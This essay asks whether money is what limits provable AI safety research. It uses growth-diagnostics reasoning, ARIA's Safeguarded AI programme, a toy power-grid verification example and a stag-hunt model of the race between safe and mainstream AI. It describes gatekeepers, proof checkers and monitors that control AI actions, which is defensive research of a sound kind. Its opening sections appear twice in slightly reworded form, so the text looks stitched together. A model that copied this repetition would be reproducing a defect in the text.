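# Is Funding the Binding Constraint on Provable AI Safety Research?

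## What is provable AI safety, and what would make money its binding constraint?

Provable AI safety is research on AI systems whose actions come with a mathematical proof of safety. In the usual design, an AI proposes an action, a second program checks a proof that the action stays within written limits, and the action goes ahead only if the proof passes. Engineers already use such proofs, in a practice called formal verification, for some software and some controllers in aircraft and cars. The newer aim is to do the same for AI systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

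In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a common name and definition to several proposals that members of the group had made separately. They begin by arguing that testing can reveal faults but can't show that none remain. If a car drives a million miles without help, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. But that estimate holds only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them.

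ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has already put £59m behind a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. ARIA says the programme originally aimed to show that AI could deliver economic value under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only with such checks in place. A more commercial plan, the bootstrap strategy, is to sell verified AI to operators of power grids, telecoms and other infrastructure and use the revenue to fund the field. That plan is most attractive if money is what the research lacks.

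### From a proposed action to a proof

Guaranteed-safe AI, the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues defined, has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI's output meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a proof certificate that other people can audit.

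A verifier needs a world model to check how an AI's output would affect the world, which is what people mostly care about. Without one, it could only check the output for a given input. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should include too many possible effects rather than too few. The specification should define how much risk a society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The AI can remain a black box because the guarantee applies to its output.

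A small invented power grid shows how the parts work. The north has most of the generators, the south has a city, and one line between them can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW). Every five minutes an AI issues a dispatch order, which sets how much power each generator produces. In one order, it proposes a total of 900 MW from the northern generators.

In the world model for this grid, power flowing south equals northern generation minus northern demand, and northern demand over the next five minutes will be between 520 and 600 MW. The specification requires that the flow never exceed 400 MW. To prove the order safe, the software checks the worst case, which is the lowest demand. If demand is 520 MW, the flow is 900 − 520 = 380 MW, and any higher demand makes the flow smaller. So the flow stays under 400 MW at every level of demand in the model, including levels that nobody has tested.

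The proof then goes to the gatekeeper, the safeguard between the AI and the generators, which lets the order through if the proof checks and blocks it otherwise. ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids as an example of the gatekeeper's work. A grid cannot stop when an order is blocked, so it needs a fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the plant to a safe state, and monitors that watch for signs that the model has gone wrong. Here a monitor would raise the alarm if measured demand fell below 520 MW.

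On a real grid, with thousands of lines and equations for how voltage and frequency change over time, finding the proof may be very hard, but checking it is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues say a proof checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. People need to trust only that small program and can use untrusted software to search for the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues also count weaker results as guarantees, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

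A careful gatekeeper will reject some harmless actions. Suppose the AI asks for 950 MW. In the worst case the flow is 430 MW, so the order can't be proved safe and the gatekeeper rejects it, although with demand at 560 MW the line would have carried a safe 390 MW. A better demand forecast would remove some of the false alarms in this grid, but better forecasts are not enough when the AI's outputs are themselves programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithmic guardrail can block all dangerous programs and only those, for any non-trivial definition of danger in terms of what programs do. A gatekeeper for such an AI has to give up either some safety or some usefulness, and any loss of usefulness falls on whoever is paying for the system.

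The guarantee holds only relative to the model and the specification. The model gap is the difference between the model and the real world. If a heatwave lowers what the line can safely carry to 350 MW and nobody updates the figure, the certificate for the 900 MW order still passes its check, but the line may overheat. The formal text can also differ from what people meant by "safe", which is the specification gap. An order that disconnected the southern city would satisfy the specification because it would bring the flow on the line to zero.

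Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in a safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an order every five minutes and ε at one in ten thousand, that probability is about 97% over a day and about 42% over thirty days. These are lower bounds, and the true chance of safety may be far higher, but only a better model will raise the bounds, however much work goes into the proof.

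A verified system needs at least a model good enough to rely on, a specification that captures what people want, and a proof. Some of these may be scarcer than others, and the same amount of funding may produce more progress on one than on another.

### The next pound

A constraint is binding if relaxing it would raise output and relaxing the others would not. The term is best known from growth diagnostics, a method the economists Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco devised to decide what a poor country should fix first. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, uses a softer, comparative definition, in which the most binding constraint is the one whose removal would bring the largest direct benefit. He distinguishes this from the largest distortion. A poor country might have an enormous tax on aircraft manufacture but gain almost nothing by abolishing it, because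 it has almost no aircraft industry.

Calling funding the binding constraint on a field of research is therefore a claim about the next pound spent, not about how much the field will need in total. A field could need a billion pounds over its lifetime and still have no good use for another million this year.

Suppose a funder has £10m for proofs, and each proof costs £100,000. The money would buy 100 proofs. But only 30 systems have a validated model and specification, and without those there is nothing to prove. Output is the smaller of the two numbers:

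output = min(budget ÷ £100,000, systems with a validated model and specification) = min(100, 30) = 30.

The funder spends £3m on 30 proofs and has £7m left over. Another £10m for proofs would not increase output, and neither would cutting the price of each proof to £50,000. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verifying each new system to fall once good specifications and scalable methods exist, but this would help only if the field were short of proofs.

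Economists would express this finding in shadow prices. *Sensitivity Analysis* defines a shadow price as the change in the result when one limit loosens by one unit and everything else stays fixed. Here the shadow price of proof money is zero, and the shadow price of a specified system is one more verified system. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that the calculation may already include part of the cost, which affects how much to pay for a specified system. Suppose the funder values a verified system at £1m. A new model and specification is then worth up to £1m if the proof money would otherwise go unspent, but only up to £900,000 if the funder could spend that money elsewhere.

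So far we have assumed that money can buy only proofs. In practice, some of it can also pay people to build models and write specifications, so the answer depends on what those cost. Proofs for the first 30 systems still cost £3m. Each system after that needs a model and a specification as well as a £100,000 proof.

| Cost of one more validated model and specification | Verified systems with £10m | Verified systems with £20m | Gain from the second £10m |
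|---|---|---|---|
| Not for sale at any price | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| £2m | 33 | 38 | 5 |
| £400,000 | 44 | 64 | 20 |
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Money is the binding constraint if specifications cost nothing, and specifications are the binding constraint if money can't buy them. Between these extremes, more money always helps somewhat, so asking whether it would help reveals little about which constraint binds. Suppose each specification costs £2m. Doubling the budget adds five systems, while a new method that cut that cost to £400,000 would add eleven without any increase in the budget. On Rodrik's comparative definition, the missing method is therefore the tighter constraint. Research money may help to find such a method, but nobody can quote a price for a discovery as they can for a proof.

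It also matters that the toy case counts verified systems, because spending can raise a visible quantity without improving the outcome people wanted. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. Yet in six of the ten countries covered by one study, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Papers, grants and new research posts could likewise increase while the number of usable specifications stayed at 30.

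Low spending on a field can mean that money is scarce or that there is little worth funding. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* describes how the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, applies growth diagnostics before it invests in a country. Under this method, a missing factor is a binding constraint only where its supply is low and demand for it is strong. A country with little lending may have banks that are reluctant to lend, or it may have few businesses worth lending to, in which case subsidised credit won't fix the underlying problem. Low spending on provable safety is open to the same two explanations. ARIA observed that very little research effort had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI because people considered them impossible or impractical. The field was underfunded if those people were wrong, but more money would have achieved little if they were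 right.

### Four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) tried to make this kind of diagnosis systematic in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, and practitioners have taken four tests from their work. The tests are whether the scarce input has a high price, whether output changes when the supply of the input does, whether people make costly attempts to get around the shortage, and whether those who need little of the input do better. These tests were designed for countries and need some adapting to fit a research field.

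Price is hard to measure here because panels ration research grants, which have no market price. Santos and Hani note that rationing makes the visible price of credit meaningless, so analysts have to estimate a shadow price. For research, a reasonable stand-in is the quality of the best proposal a funder rejects for lack of cash. If panels are rejecting teams that already have a validated model and a clear specification, the shadow price of money is high. If funders struggle to find enough good work to spend their budgets on, it is low. If specifications were the scarce input, the high price would show up in the pay of people who can write them, or in the months a proof team waits for a model it can use.

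By this test, schooling doesn't appear to be the binding constraint in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, even though workers there have on average 2.2 fewer years of it than workers in the rest of the country. Santos and Hani report that Chiapas workers earn 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin. If skills were what employers there lacked most, they would probably pay more for the few skilled workers they could find.

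The test of movement is to check what happened to output after the supply of money or another input changed. If money is the binding constraint, a large grant should lead to more verified systems within a few years, and a cut should lead to fewer. If specifications are the constraint, the release of a good public model of a power grid should lead to several new proofs without any new grant. Rodrik adds that a constant cannot explain a change, so if output jumps while budgets stay flat, something other than money has changed. I don't expect clear results, though, because the field is young, there are few funding shocks to study, and there are long delays between a grant and a result.

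## What is provable AI safety, and what would make money its binding constraint?

Provable AI safety is research on AI systems whose actions come with a mathematical proof of safety. In the usual design, an AI proposes an action, a second program checks a proof that the action stays within written limits, and the action goes ahead only if the proof passes. Engineers already use such proofs, a practice called formal verification, for some software and some controllers in aircraft and cars. Researchers now want to do the same for AI systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

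In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave a common name and definition to several proposals that members of the group had made separately. Their case starts from the fact that testing can find faults but can't show that there are no others. If a car drives a million miles without human help, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, but that inference holds only while driving conditions stay the same. They may not, because human drivers may behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

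ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has already put £59m into a programme called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. According to ARIA, the original aim was to show that AI could deliver economic value under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should run only with such checks. A more commercial plan, the bootstrap strategy, would sell verified AI to operators of power grids, telecoms and other infrastructure and use the revenue to fund the field. That plan is most attractive if a lack of money is what limits the research.

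### From a proposed action to a proof

Guaranteed-safe AI, the family of approaches that Dalrymple and colleagues defined, has three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks whether the AI's output meets the specification relative to the model and produces a proof certificate that other people can audit.

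Without a world model, a verifier could only check the AI's output for a given input, but people mostly care about how that output affects the world. The model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, should err towards allowing for too many possibilities. The specification should express how much risk a society will accept, ideally after public deliberation. The AI itself can remain a black box, because the guarantee can apply to its output.

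A small, invented power grid shows how the parts work. Most of the generators are in the north, a city is in the south, and the one line between them can safely carry 400 megawatts (MW). Every five minutes, an AI issues a dispatch order, which sets how much power each generator produces. In one order, it proposes that the northern generators produce 900 MW in total.

In the world model for this grid, power flowing south equals northern generation minus northern demand, and northern demand over the next five minutes will be between 520 and 600 MW. The specification is that the flow must never exceed 400 MW. To prove the order safe, the software checks the worst case, which is the lowest demand. At 520 MW, the flow is 900 − 520 = 380 MW, and any higher demand makes the flow smaller. So the flow stays under 400 MW at every level of demand in the model, including levels that nobody has tested.

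The proof then goes to the gatekeeper, a safeguard between the AI and the generators that lets the order through if the certificate checks and blocks it otherwise. ARIA (2024) gave balancing electricity grids as an example of the gatekeeper's work. Because a grid cannot stop when an order is blocked, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a trustworthy backup system that can bring the plant to a safe state. They also recommend monitors that watch for signs that the model has gone wrong. Here a monitor would raise the alarm if measured demand fell below 520 MW.

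Finding the proof may be very hard for a real grid, with its thousands of power lines and equations for how voltage and frequency change over time, but checking it is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code, so people need to trust only that program and can leave the search to software they do not trust. They also count weaker results as guarantees, such as a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

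A careful gatekeeper will reject some harmless actions. Suppose the AI orders 950 MW. In the worst case the flow is 430 MW, so the order can't be proved safe and the gatekeeper rejects it, even though the line would have carried a safe 390 MW with demand at 560 MW. A better demand forecast would prevent some of these false alarms in this grid, but better forecasts are not enough when the AI's outputs are programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, for any non-trivial definition of danger based on what programs do, no algorithmic guardrail can block all dangerous programs and only those. A gatekeeper that lets nothing dangerous through must therefore also block some harmless programs, which the customer then can't use.

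The guarantee holds only relative to the model and the specification. If a heatwave lowers what the line can safely carry to 350 MW and nobody updates the figure, the certificate for the 900 MW order still passes its check, but the line may overheat. This difference between the model and the real world is the model gap. The specification gap is the difference between the formal text and what people meant by "safe". For example, an order that disconnected the southern city would satisfy the specification because it would bring the flow on the line to zero.

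Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include uncertainty about the model in the safety guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an order every five minutes and an ε of one in ten thousand, this lower bound is about 97% over a day and about 42% over thirty days. The true chance of safety may be far higher, but raising the bound requires a better model rather than more work on the proof.

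So a verified system requires someone to produce at least three things: a model good enough to rely on, a specification that captures what people want, and a proof. Some may be scarcer than others, and money may buy some faster than others.

### The next pound

A binding constraint is the limit whose relaxation would raise output, when relaxing the others would not. The term is central to growth diagnostics, a method that the economists Ricardo Hausmann, Dani Rodrik and Andrés Velasco devised to decide what a poor country should fix first. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, uses a weaker, comparative definition, in which the most binding constraint is the one whose removal would bring the largest direct benefit. He distinguishes this from the largest distortion. For example, a poor country with no significant aircraft industry would gain almost nothing by abolishing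 an enormous tax on aircraft manufacture.

To call funding the binding constraint on a field of research is therefore a claim about what the next pound would achieve, not about how much the field will need in total. A field could need a billion pounds over its lifetime and still have no good use for another million this year.

Suppose a funder has £10m for proofs, and each proof costs £100,000. The money would buy 100 proofs. But only 30 systems have a validated model and specification, and without those there is nothing to prove. Output is the smaller of the two numbers:

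output = min(budget ÷ £100,000, systems with a validated model and specification) = min(100, 30) = 30.

The funder spends £3m and has £7m left over. Output would stay at 30 proofs even if the funder had another £10m for proofs or each proof cost only £50,000. This matters because Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verifying each new system to fall once good specifications and scalable methods exist, and that would help only a field that is short of proofs.

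*Sensitivity Analysis* defines a shadow price as the change in the result when one limit loosens by one unit and everything else stays fixed. Here the shadow price of proof money is zero, and the shadow price of one more specified system is one more verified system. *The Precise Management Meaning of a Shadow Price* warns that the calculation may already include part of the cost, which affects how much a funder should pay for that specified system. If the funder values a verified system at £1m and the proof money would otherwise lie idle, a new model and specification is worth up to £1m. If the funder could spend the £100,000 of proof money elsewhere, it is worth up to £900,000.

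So far we have assumed that money can buy only proofs. In practice, some of it can also pay people to build models and write specifications, so the answer depends on what those cost. The first 30 systems still cost £3m, but each one after that needs a model and a specification as well as a £100,000 proof.

| Cost of one more validated model and specification | Verified systems with £10m | Verified systems with £20m | Gain from the second £10m |
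|---|---|---|---|
| Not for sale at any price | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| £2m | 33 | 38 | 5 |
| £400,000 | 44 | 64 | 20 |
| Nothing | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Specifications are the binding constraint if money cannot buy them, and money is the binding constraint if they cost nothing. Between these extremes, more money always yields something, so asking whether it would help tells us little about which constraint binds. If each specification costs £2m, doubling the budget adds five systems, while a new method that cut the cost to £400,000 would add eleven on the same budget. On Rodrik's comparative definition, the lack of such a method is the tighter constraint. Research money may help to find one, but nobody can quote a price for a discovery as they can for a proof.

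The toy case counts verified systems, and the choice of what to count also matters, because spending can raise a visible quantity without improving what people wanted. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) reports that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010. Yet in six of the ten countries that Kaffenberger and Pritchett examined in 2017, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. Similarly, the number of papers, grants and research posts could grow while the number of usable specifications in the toy case stayed at 30.

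Low spending does not show that money is scarce, either. MCC's *Constraints Analysis* describes how the Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, applies growth diagnostics before it invests in a country. A missing factor is a binding constraint only where its supply is low and demand for it is strong. A country may have little lending because its banks are reluctant to lend, or because few businesses are in a position to borrow, in which case subsidised credit does not fix the underlying problem. Low spending on provable safety is ambiguous in the same way. ARIA observed that very little research effort had gone into quantitative safety guarantees for AI, and attributed this to a belief that they were impossible or impractical. The field was underfunded if that belief was wrong, but if it was right, more money could have achieved little.

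### Four tests

Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008) tried to make this kind of diagnosis systematic in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, and both MCC and Santos and Hani use four of their tests. Analysts check whether the scarce input has a high price, whether output changes with the amount of the input, whether people make costly attempts to get around the shortage, and whether those who need little of the input do better. Economists designed these tests for countries, so the tests need some adapting to fit a research field.

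Research grants have no market price because panels ration them, so the price of funding is hard to measure. Santos and Hani note that rationing makes the visible price of credit meaningless, so analysts have to estimate a shadow price. For research, a reasonable stand-in is the quality of the best proposal a funder turns down for lack of cash. If panels are rejecting teams that already have a validated model and a clear specification, the shadow price of money is high. If funders struggle to spend their budgets on good work, it is low. If specifications were the scarce input, the scarcity would show up in the pay of people who can write them, or in the months a proof team waits for a model it can use.

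This test can count against an obvious candidate, as it does for education in Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state. Workers there have on average 2.2 fewer years of schooling than other Mexican workers. If skills were what employers there lacked most, one would expect employers to pay more for them. But Santos and Hani report that Chiapas workers earn 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, gender and ethnic origin, and that worse schools do not explain the gap.

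The test of movement is to check what happened after the supply of an input changed. If money is the binding constraint, a large grant should lead to more verified systems within a few years, and a cut should lead to fewer. If specifications are the binding constraint, the release of a good public model of a power grid should lead to a series of new proofs without any new grant. Rodrik adds that a constant cannot explain a change, so if output jumps while budgets stay flat, something other than money has changed. The test is unlikely to give clear results in this field, which is young and has had few funding shocks to study and long delays between a grant and a result.

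People also try to work around a binding constraint. Researchers short of money would work unpaid in the evenings, take on consultancy, or start a company to fund the research. The bootstrap strategy looks like a workaround of this kind, although its backers may also want customers for legitimacy. Researchers short of specifications would instead pick problems that already have a specification, try to learn one from data, or settle for a proxy that is easier to measure.

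Hausmann illustrated the last test with the Sahara, in a passage that Hahn reproduces in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*. Camels, which need little water, do well there, while hippopotamuses hardly exist, which suggests that water is the binding constraint. If money is the binding constraint in provable safety, theoretical work that needs only one salary and little equipment should do well while large engineering projects struggle. If specifications are the binding constraint, work should do well wherever a specification already exists. For example, when a program is translated from C into Rust, the old program largely defines what the new one must do. There is no comparable starting point for specifying a household robot that must never harm anyone.

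The robot is also the more expensive project, so we can't use this comparison to distinguish between the two shortages. Better evidence would come from comparing a project that is cheap to run but very hard to specify, such as a chatbot that never gives harmful advice, with one that is expensive but has a clear specification, such as a verified microprocessor.

Asking researchers what holds them back may not identify the binding constraint. Hahn reports Rodrik's doubt about asking firms, which is that successful ones may name the wrong problem. Hahn replies that firms that have adapted to a shortage would probably still worry about it, as a camel would about water, but he allows that the limits on existing firms may differ from those that stop new firms from forming. A survey of working researchers has the same limitation, because it cannot include teams that never formed.

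Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint, but he thinks the exercise is worthwhile because anyone who recommends a remedy has to name the constraint it would relax and give evidence for it. A wrong diagnosis can also do harm. In his example, foreign finance flowing into a country whose firms lack good investments pushes up the currency and hurts exporters. Similarly, large grants to a field with too few qualified people could push up salaries, and funders who saw few results might hesitate to fund it again.

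### Three claims about money

"More money would help" is the easiest claim to defend. In the toy case, it is true whenever the funder can afford to buy specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar claim when they write that their agenda deserves substantially more attention and resources.

Anyone who claims that money is the main limit has to show that the next million pounds would do more than a better modelling method, more trained people or a willing customer would. If each specification costs £2m, the claim fails, even though every extra £10m still pays for about five systems.

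Money can be the main limit today even if money alone would not be enough to finish the work. Suppose specifications cost £400,000 each for the next 30 systems, but specifications for the rest need ideas that nobody has. Up to a budget of £18m, each further £500,000 yields another verified system, and lifting the ceiling of 60 would change nothing. Past £18m, extra money yields nothing. Real cases are rarely this simple. MCC usually finds two or three binding constraints in a country at once, and Rodrik stresses that they change over time.

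The bootstrap strategy can work even if money alone is not enough, but money must remain the main constraint for as long as it takes to win infrastructure customers, collect the revenue and spend it.

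## Why would infrastructure revenue pay for safety research?

Power grid operators have commercial reasons to want AI with a proof of reliability. Better dispatch saves fuel, but one bad order can black out a city, so a controller that is right nearly all the time may be worth little to them. The bootstrap strategy is to sell operators the reliability they need. If the same tools can also contain more dangerous AI, the revenue would fund safety research that grid customers would never have commissioned.

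*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, argued for starting with infrastructure. Dalrymple planned to end the programme with a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials or mobile networks, where AI with quantitative guarantees would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. He hoped that success would persuade scientists that guaranteed AI was a practical way to manage physical systems, and that the same methods would later help defend people against rogue AIs.

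An infrastructure operator would be buying a failure rate it can plan around. On *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the example of power infrastructure, where a verifier might show that an AI's plans have a one-in-a-million chance of leaving their permitted tolerances. Nora Ammann, another co-author and now the ARIA programme's director, compared this with bridges. By her account, about a quarter of bridges in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas engineers can now state a very small probability of collapse for a given bridge and load. Operators already expect such figures from civil engineers, so they could ask a software supplier for one even if they weren't worried about rogue AI.

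### What the programme set out to disprove

Dalrymple organised the programme around three sceptical claims. The first is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. In response, he planned a tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians write and refine models and specifications of their own systems. The models would also have to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a grid model.

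The second claim is that, even if such specifications are possible, training an AI to provably satisfy one would not be economically competitive. To counter this, Dalrymple wanted a learned controller for some important and complex system, with proven bounds on its risk. It would have to perform better and handle adverse events better than controllers without certificates, though only in simulation.

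The third claim is that nobody would use verified AI even if it worked, because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. A simulation can't test this, so Dalrymple wanted an organisation to run the system in production. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for teams to build applications, set a stretch goal of having an operator use the system in practice by 2028.

Revenue provides direct evidence only on the claims about competition and adoption. A sale shows that somebody adopted the system. If the buyer could have chosen an uncertified system, and the price covers the supplier's costs, the sale is also evidence that verified AI can compete. But a sale is weak evidence that the specification is right. The operator of the small grid described earlier could profit for years without noticing that its specification allowed orders that would cut off the southern city, as long as the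 AI never proposed one. At most, sales would show that somebody had written a specification good enough to sell in that one field.

### Choosing the first applications

In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple listed seven criteria that an early application would probably meet:

- **Scalability:** the same problem comes in many sizes, from almost trivial to one whose solution would change the industry.
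- **Known in principle:** scientists broadly agree on how the system works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts".
- **Predictable in principle:** small differences in the starting conditions do not swamp the forecast.
- **Need for high trust:** unreliability is what currently keeps AI out of the field.
- **Absence of bias:** the data and the AI models involved are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
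- **Large-scale relevance:** automated control of the system would bring large social and economic benefits.
- **An existing baseline:** operators already have some approximate or costly way of doing the job, which the new system can be measured against.

A power grid does well on most of these. Engineers understand the physics, the operator has measurements, and anyone can draw a two-node grid before attempting one with thousands of nodes.

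The criteria "known in principle" and "predictable in principle" matter most for the question of money. They exclude unsolved science and chaotic behaviour, two of the main reasons a team might fail to build a good world model. That is sensible for a first demonstration, but it means the earliest revenue would come from fields where a good world model is unusually easy to build, so commercial success there would be weak evidence about harder fields. Dalrymple did not apply the criteria strictly at the exploratory stage. His list of possible applications included weather prediction and robots in human environments, which both look hard to reconcile with them.

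Dalrymple set the bar for large-scale relevance at benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. He wanted the final demonstration to be in a setting where full deployment had an estimated net present value, meaning the value today of all its future benefits, of billions of pounds. ARIA then made a total value of billions the test for every application. The annual and total figures are compatible, because a benefit of £200m a year for ever is worth about £3.75bn today at a discount rate of 5.33%, the rate he uses elsewhere in the thesis.

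Both figures are thresholds for choosing projects, not sales forecasts. They cover the benefits of full deployment to everyone, including electricity customers. A supplier with one pilot would collect a very small part of those benefits.

ARIA also left verified software out of its 2024 call, although it judged it highly suitable for a simple gatekeeper and planned a separate call for it. ARIA wanted applications that would change people's minds, and AI researchers already considered verified software possible and valuable. A company that needed revenue would probably have started with this easier market.

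### Why 5% of the value might be enough

The thesis includes a game-theoretic argument for why guaranteed AI should earn something along the way. Two players, which could be countries or companies, each choose between mainstream AI and a safe path on which they use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. The safe path lasts T years, until those systems have ended the period of acute risk. During that time, the player earns only a fraction α₀ of what unconstrained AI would have earned, and after it the player earns the full amount. With future income discounted at 5.33% a year, the share of total value that survives the delay is:

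α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ, where γ = 1/1.0533.

Here γᵀ is the share of all discounted value that arrives after year T, about 59% for a ten-year path. Dalrymple hoped for a ten-year path with α₀ at 16.9%, which makes α about 66%.

He then assumes that mainstream AI ends in an accident, worth zero to everyone, with probability 50%, and that safe AI does so with probability 0.6%. A player who takes the safe path against a mainstream rival wins the race only 5% of the time. Losing to a mainstream winner leaves a player with 10% of the winner's value, if there is no accident, while losing to a safe winner costs almost nothing. On a scale where 1 means winning with unconstrained AI and no accident, each player can expect the following:

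| Own choice | Rival chooses safe path | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the rival is on the safe path, a player gets 0.66 by staying on it and 0.51 by leaving. Both staying is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by switching alone. Both racing is also an equilibrium, because a player whose rival races gets 0.28 by racing and only 0.08 by staying on the safe path. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating, but each has to trust the other to cooperate too. Proof certificates could provide some of that trust. Dalrymple wanted the programme's open tools to let rival developers check certificates from one another's systems.

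The thresholds come from comparing the payoffs of staying and leaving when the rival is safe. With Dalrymple's parameters, staying yields about 0.989α and leaving yields about 0.475 + 0.049α, so cooperation holds when α is at least about 0.505. If safe AI earns 5% of the value of unconstrained AI, the path can last about 14 years. Dalrymple gives the conditions in round numbers, as less than 15 years and more than 5%, but a path of exactly 15 years would need about 9%.

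The 5% makes surprisingly little difference. If safe AI earned nothing at all, cooperation would still hold for about 13 years, so on a ten-year path the players would cooperate without any revenue. What keeps them there is the belief that mainstream AI has an even chance of ending in disaster. Dalrymple chose 50% as a "minimally confident" figure, on mathematical grounds rather than from evidence about accidents. Changing only that number changes the result a great deal:

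| Believed chance of an accident with mainstream AI | Longest safe path if it earns 5% | Earnings needed for a ten-year path |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 years | None |
| 25% | 6 years | 40% |
| 10% | 2 years | 78% |

Players who put the accident risk at 10% would stay on a ten-year path only if verified AI earned most of what unconstrained AI could. In Dalrymple's sensitivity analysis, which uses a discount rate of 1%, low accident risks also make the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Commercial value is therefore most useful for persuading the players who worry least about accidents, who would also need the most of it.

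The income in this game goes to the players to compensate them for waiting, and does not pay for research. Research funding could help only by making the safe path shorter or more profitable, and it could do that only if a lack of money was holding the research back.

### Cash and proof of demand

Revenue from infrastructure pays for salaries and computing. It is also evidence of demand, which gives investors, regulators and other developers a reason to think that verified AI is worth building. These uses require very different amounts. One operator paying a full commercial price might be enough to prove demand, even if the supplier spent far more on the system than it earned. To fund a research field, suppliers would need to profit from many customers, year after year. A free, grant-funded pilot can show that the system works, but it brings in no revenue and is little evidence of what operators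 would pay.

In its publications, ARIA justifies the applications mainly as demonstrations. In 2024, it wanted them to serve as a proof of concept and encourage further research that would repeat the result in other fields. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's April call for teams to plan a machine-learning organisation, gave the same two purposes. Ammann's thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, replaced Dalrymple's in 2026 after a change of course. It says that commercialisation may help drive adoption and attract further investment. Investment brings in money, but investors expect a return, and a theorem about specifications may never produce one.

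ARIA's plans for the machine-learning work include the idea of a self-supporting organisation. Its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* announced a single grant of £18m and left applicants to propose an economic model and ways of raising outside money. In June 2025, the call for full proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for a plan to secure long-term funding from other sources and at least £3.6m of outside commitments at the start. It also asked applicants "what (if any)" model for economic returns they intended to adopt.

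An applicant could have proposed the bootstrap strategy. ARIA even suggested that an established infrastructure company might create a non-profit affiliate to become a pioneering supplier of guaranteed-safe AI. But by writing "if any", ARIA also allowed for an organisation that relied on donations and had no customers. Revenue was therefore only one way to pay for the research, whereas the bootstrap strategy relies on sales to fund the field. ARIA later moved the £18m to other work.

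### From a sale to a research budget

For sales to carry the field, the developer has to capture a good part of the value it creates and spend the surplus on research. The paid work also has to advance the work that nobody pays for. These premises multiply:

useful research = value created × share captured × share reinvested × share that transfers.

Suppose verified dispatch creates £200m of value a year, and the developer keeps 10% of that as profit and reinvests 20% of the profit in research. If a quarter of that research also helps with safety problems that no customer pays to solve, the field gains £200m × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = £1m a year.

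The percentages are invented, but ARIA's budget gives a sense of scale. Its £59m programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, or about £17m a year. To reinvest that much at the same rates, developers would need applications that created about £850m of value a year, and more if some of the research did not transfer. One pilot would not create that much value, but several successes of the size Dalrymple wanted could.

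How much revenue a developer captures depends partly on who owns each part of the technology. Under Dalrymple's revised thesis, the tools for writing models and specifications, and for checking proofs, would be open source. He wanted them to spread quickly, and thought that a patchwork of proprietary rights would make it harder for developers to verify one another's certificates. The machine-learning organisation could patent its methods, although he expected it to keep most of them as trade secrets, and it could license them to the companies building applications. Those companies would own their products. Most sales revenue would therefore go to the application companies, and the tools everyone depended on would earn no licence fees.

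The machine-learning organisation might also have had to refuse profitable customers. Dalrymple expected its methods to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents, so he wanted it to review every release, including commercial licences.

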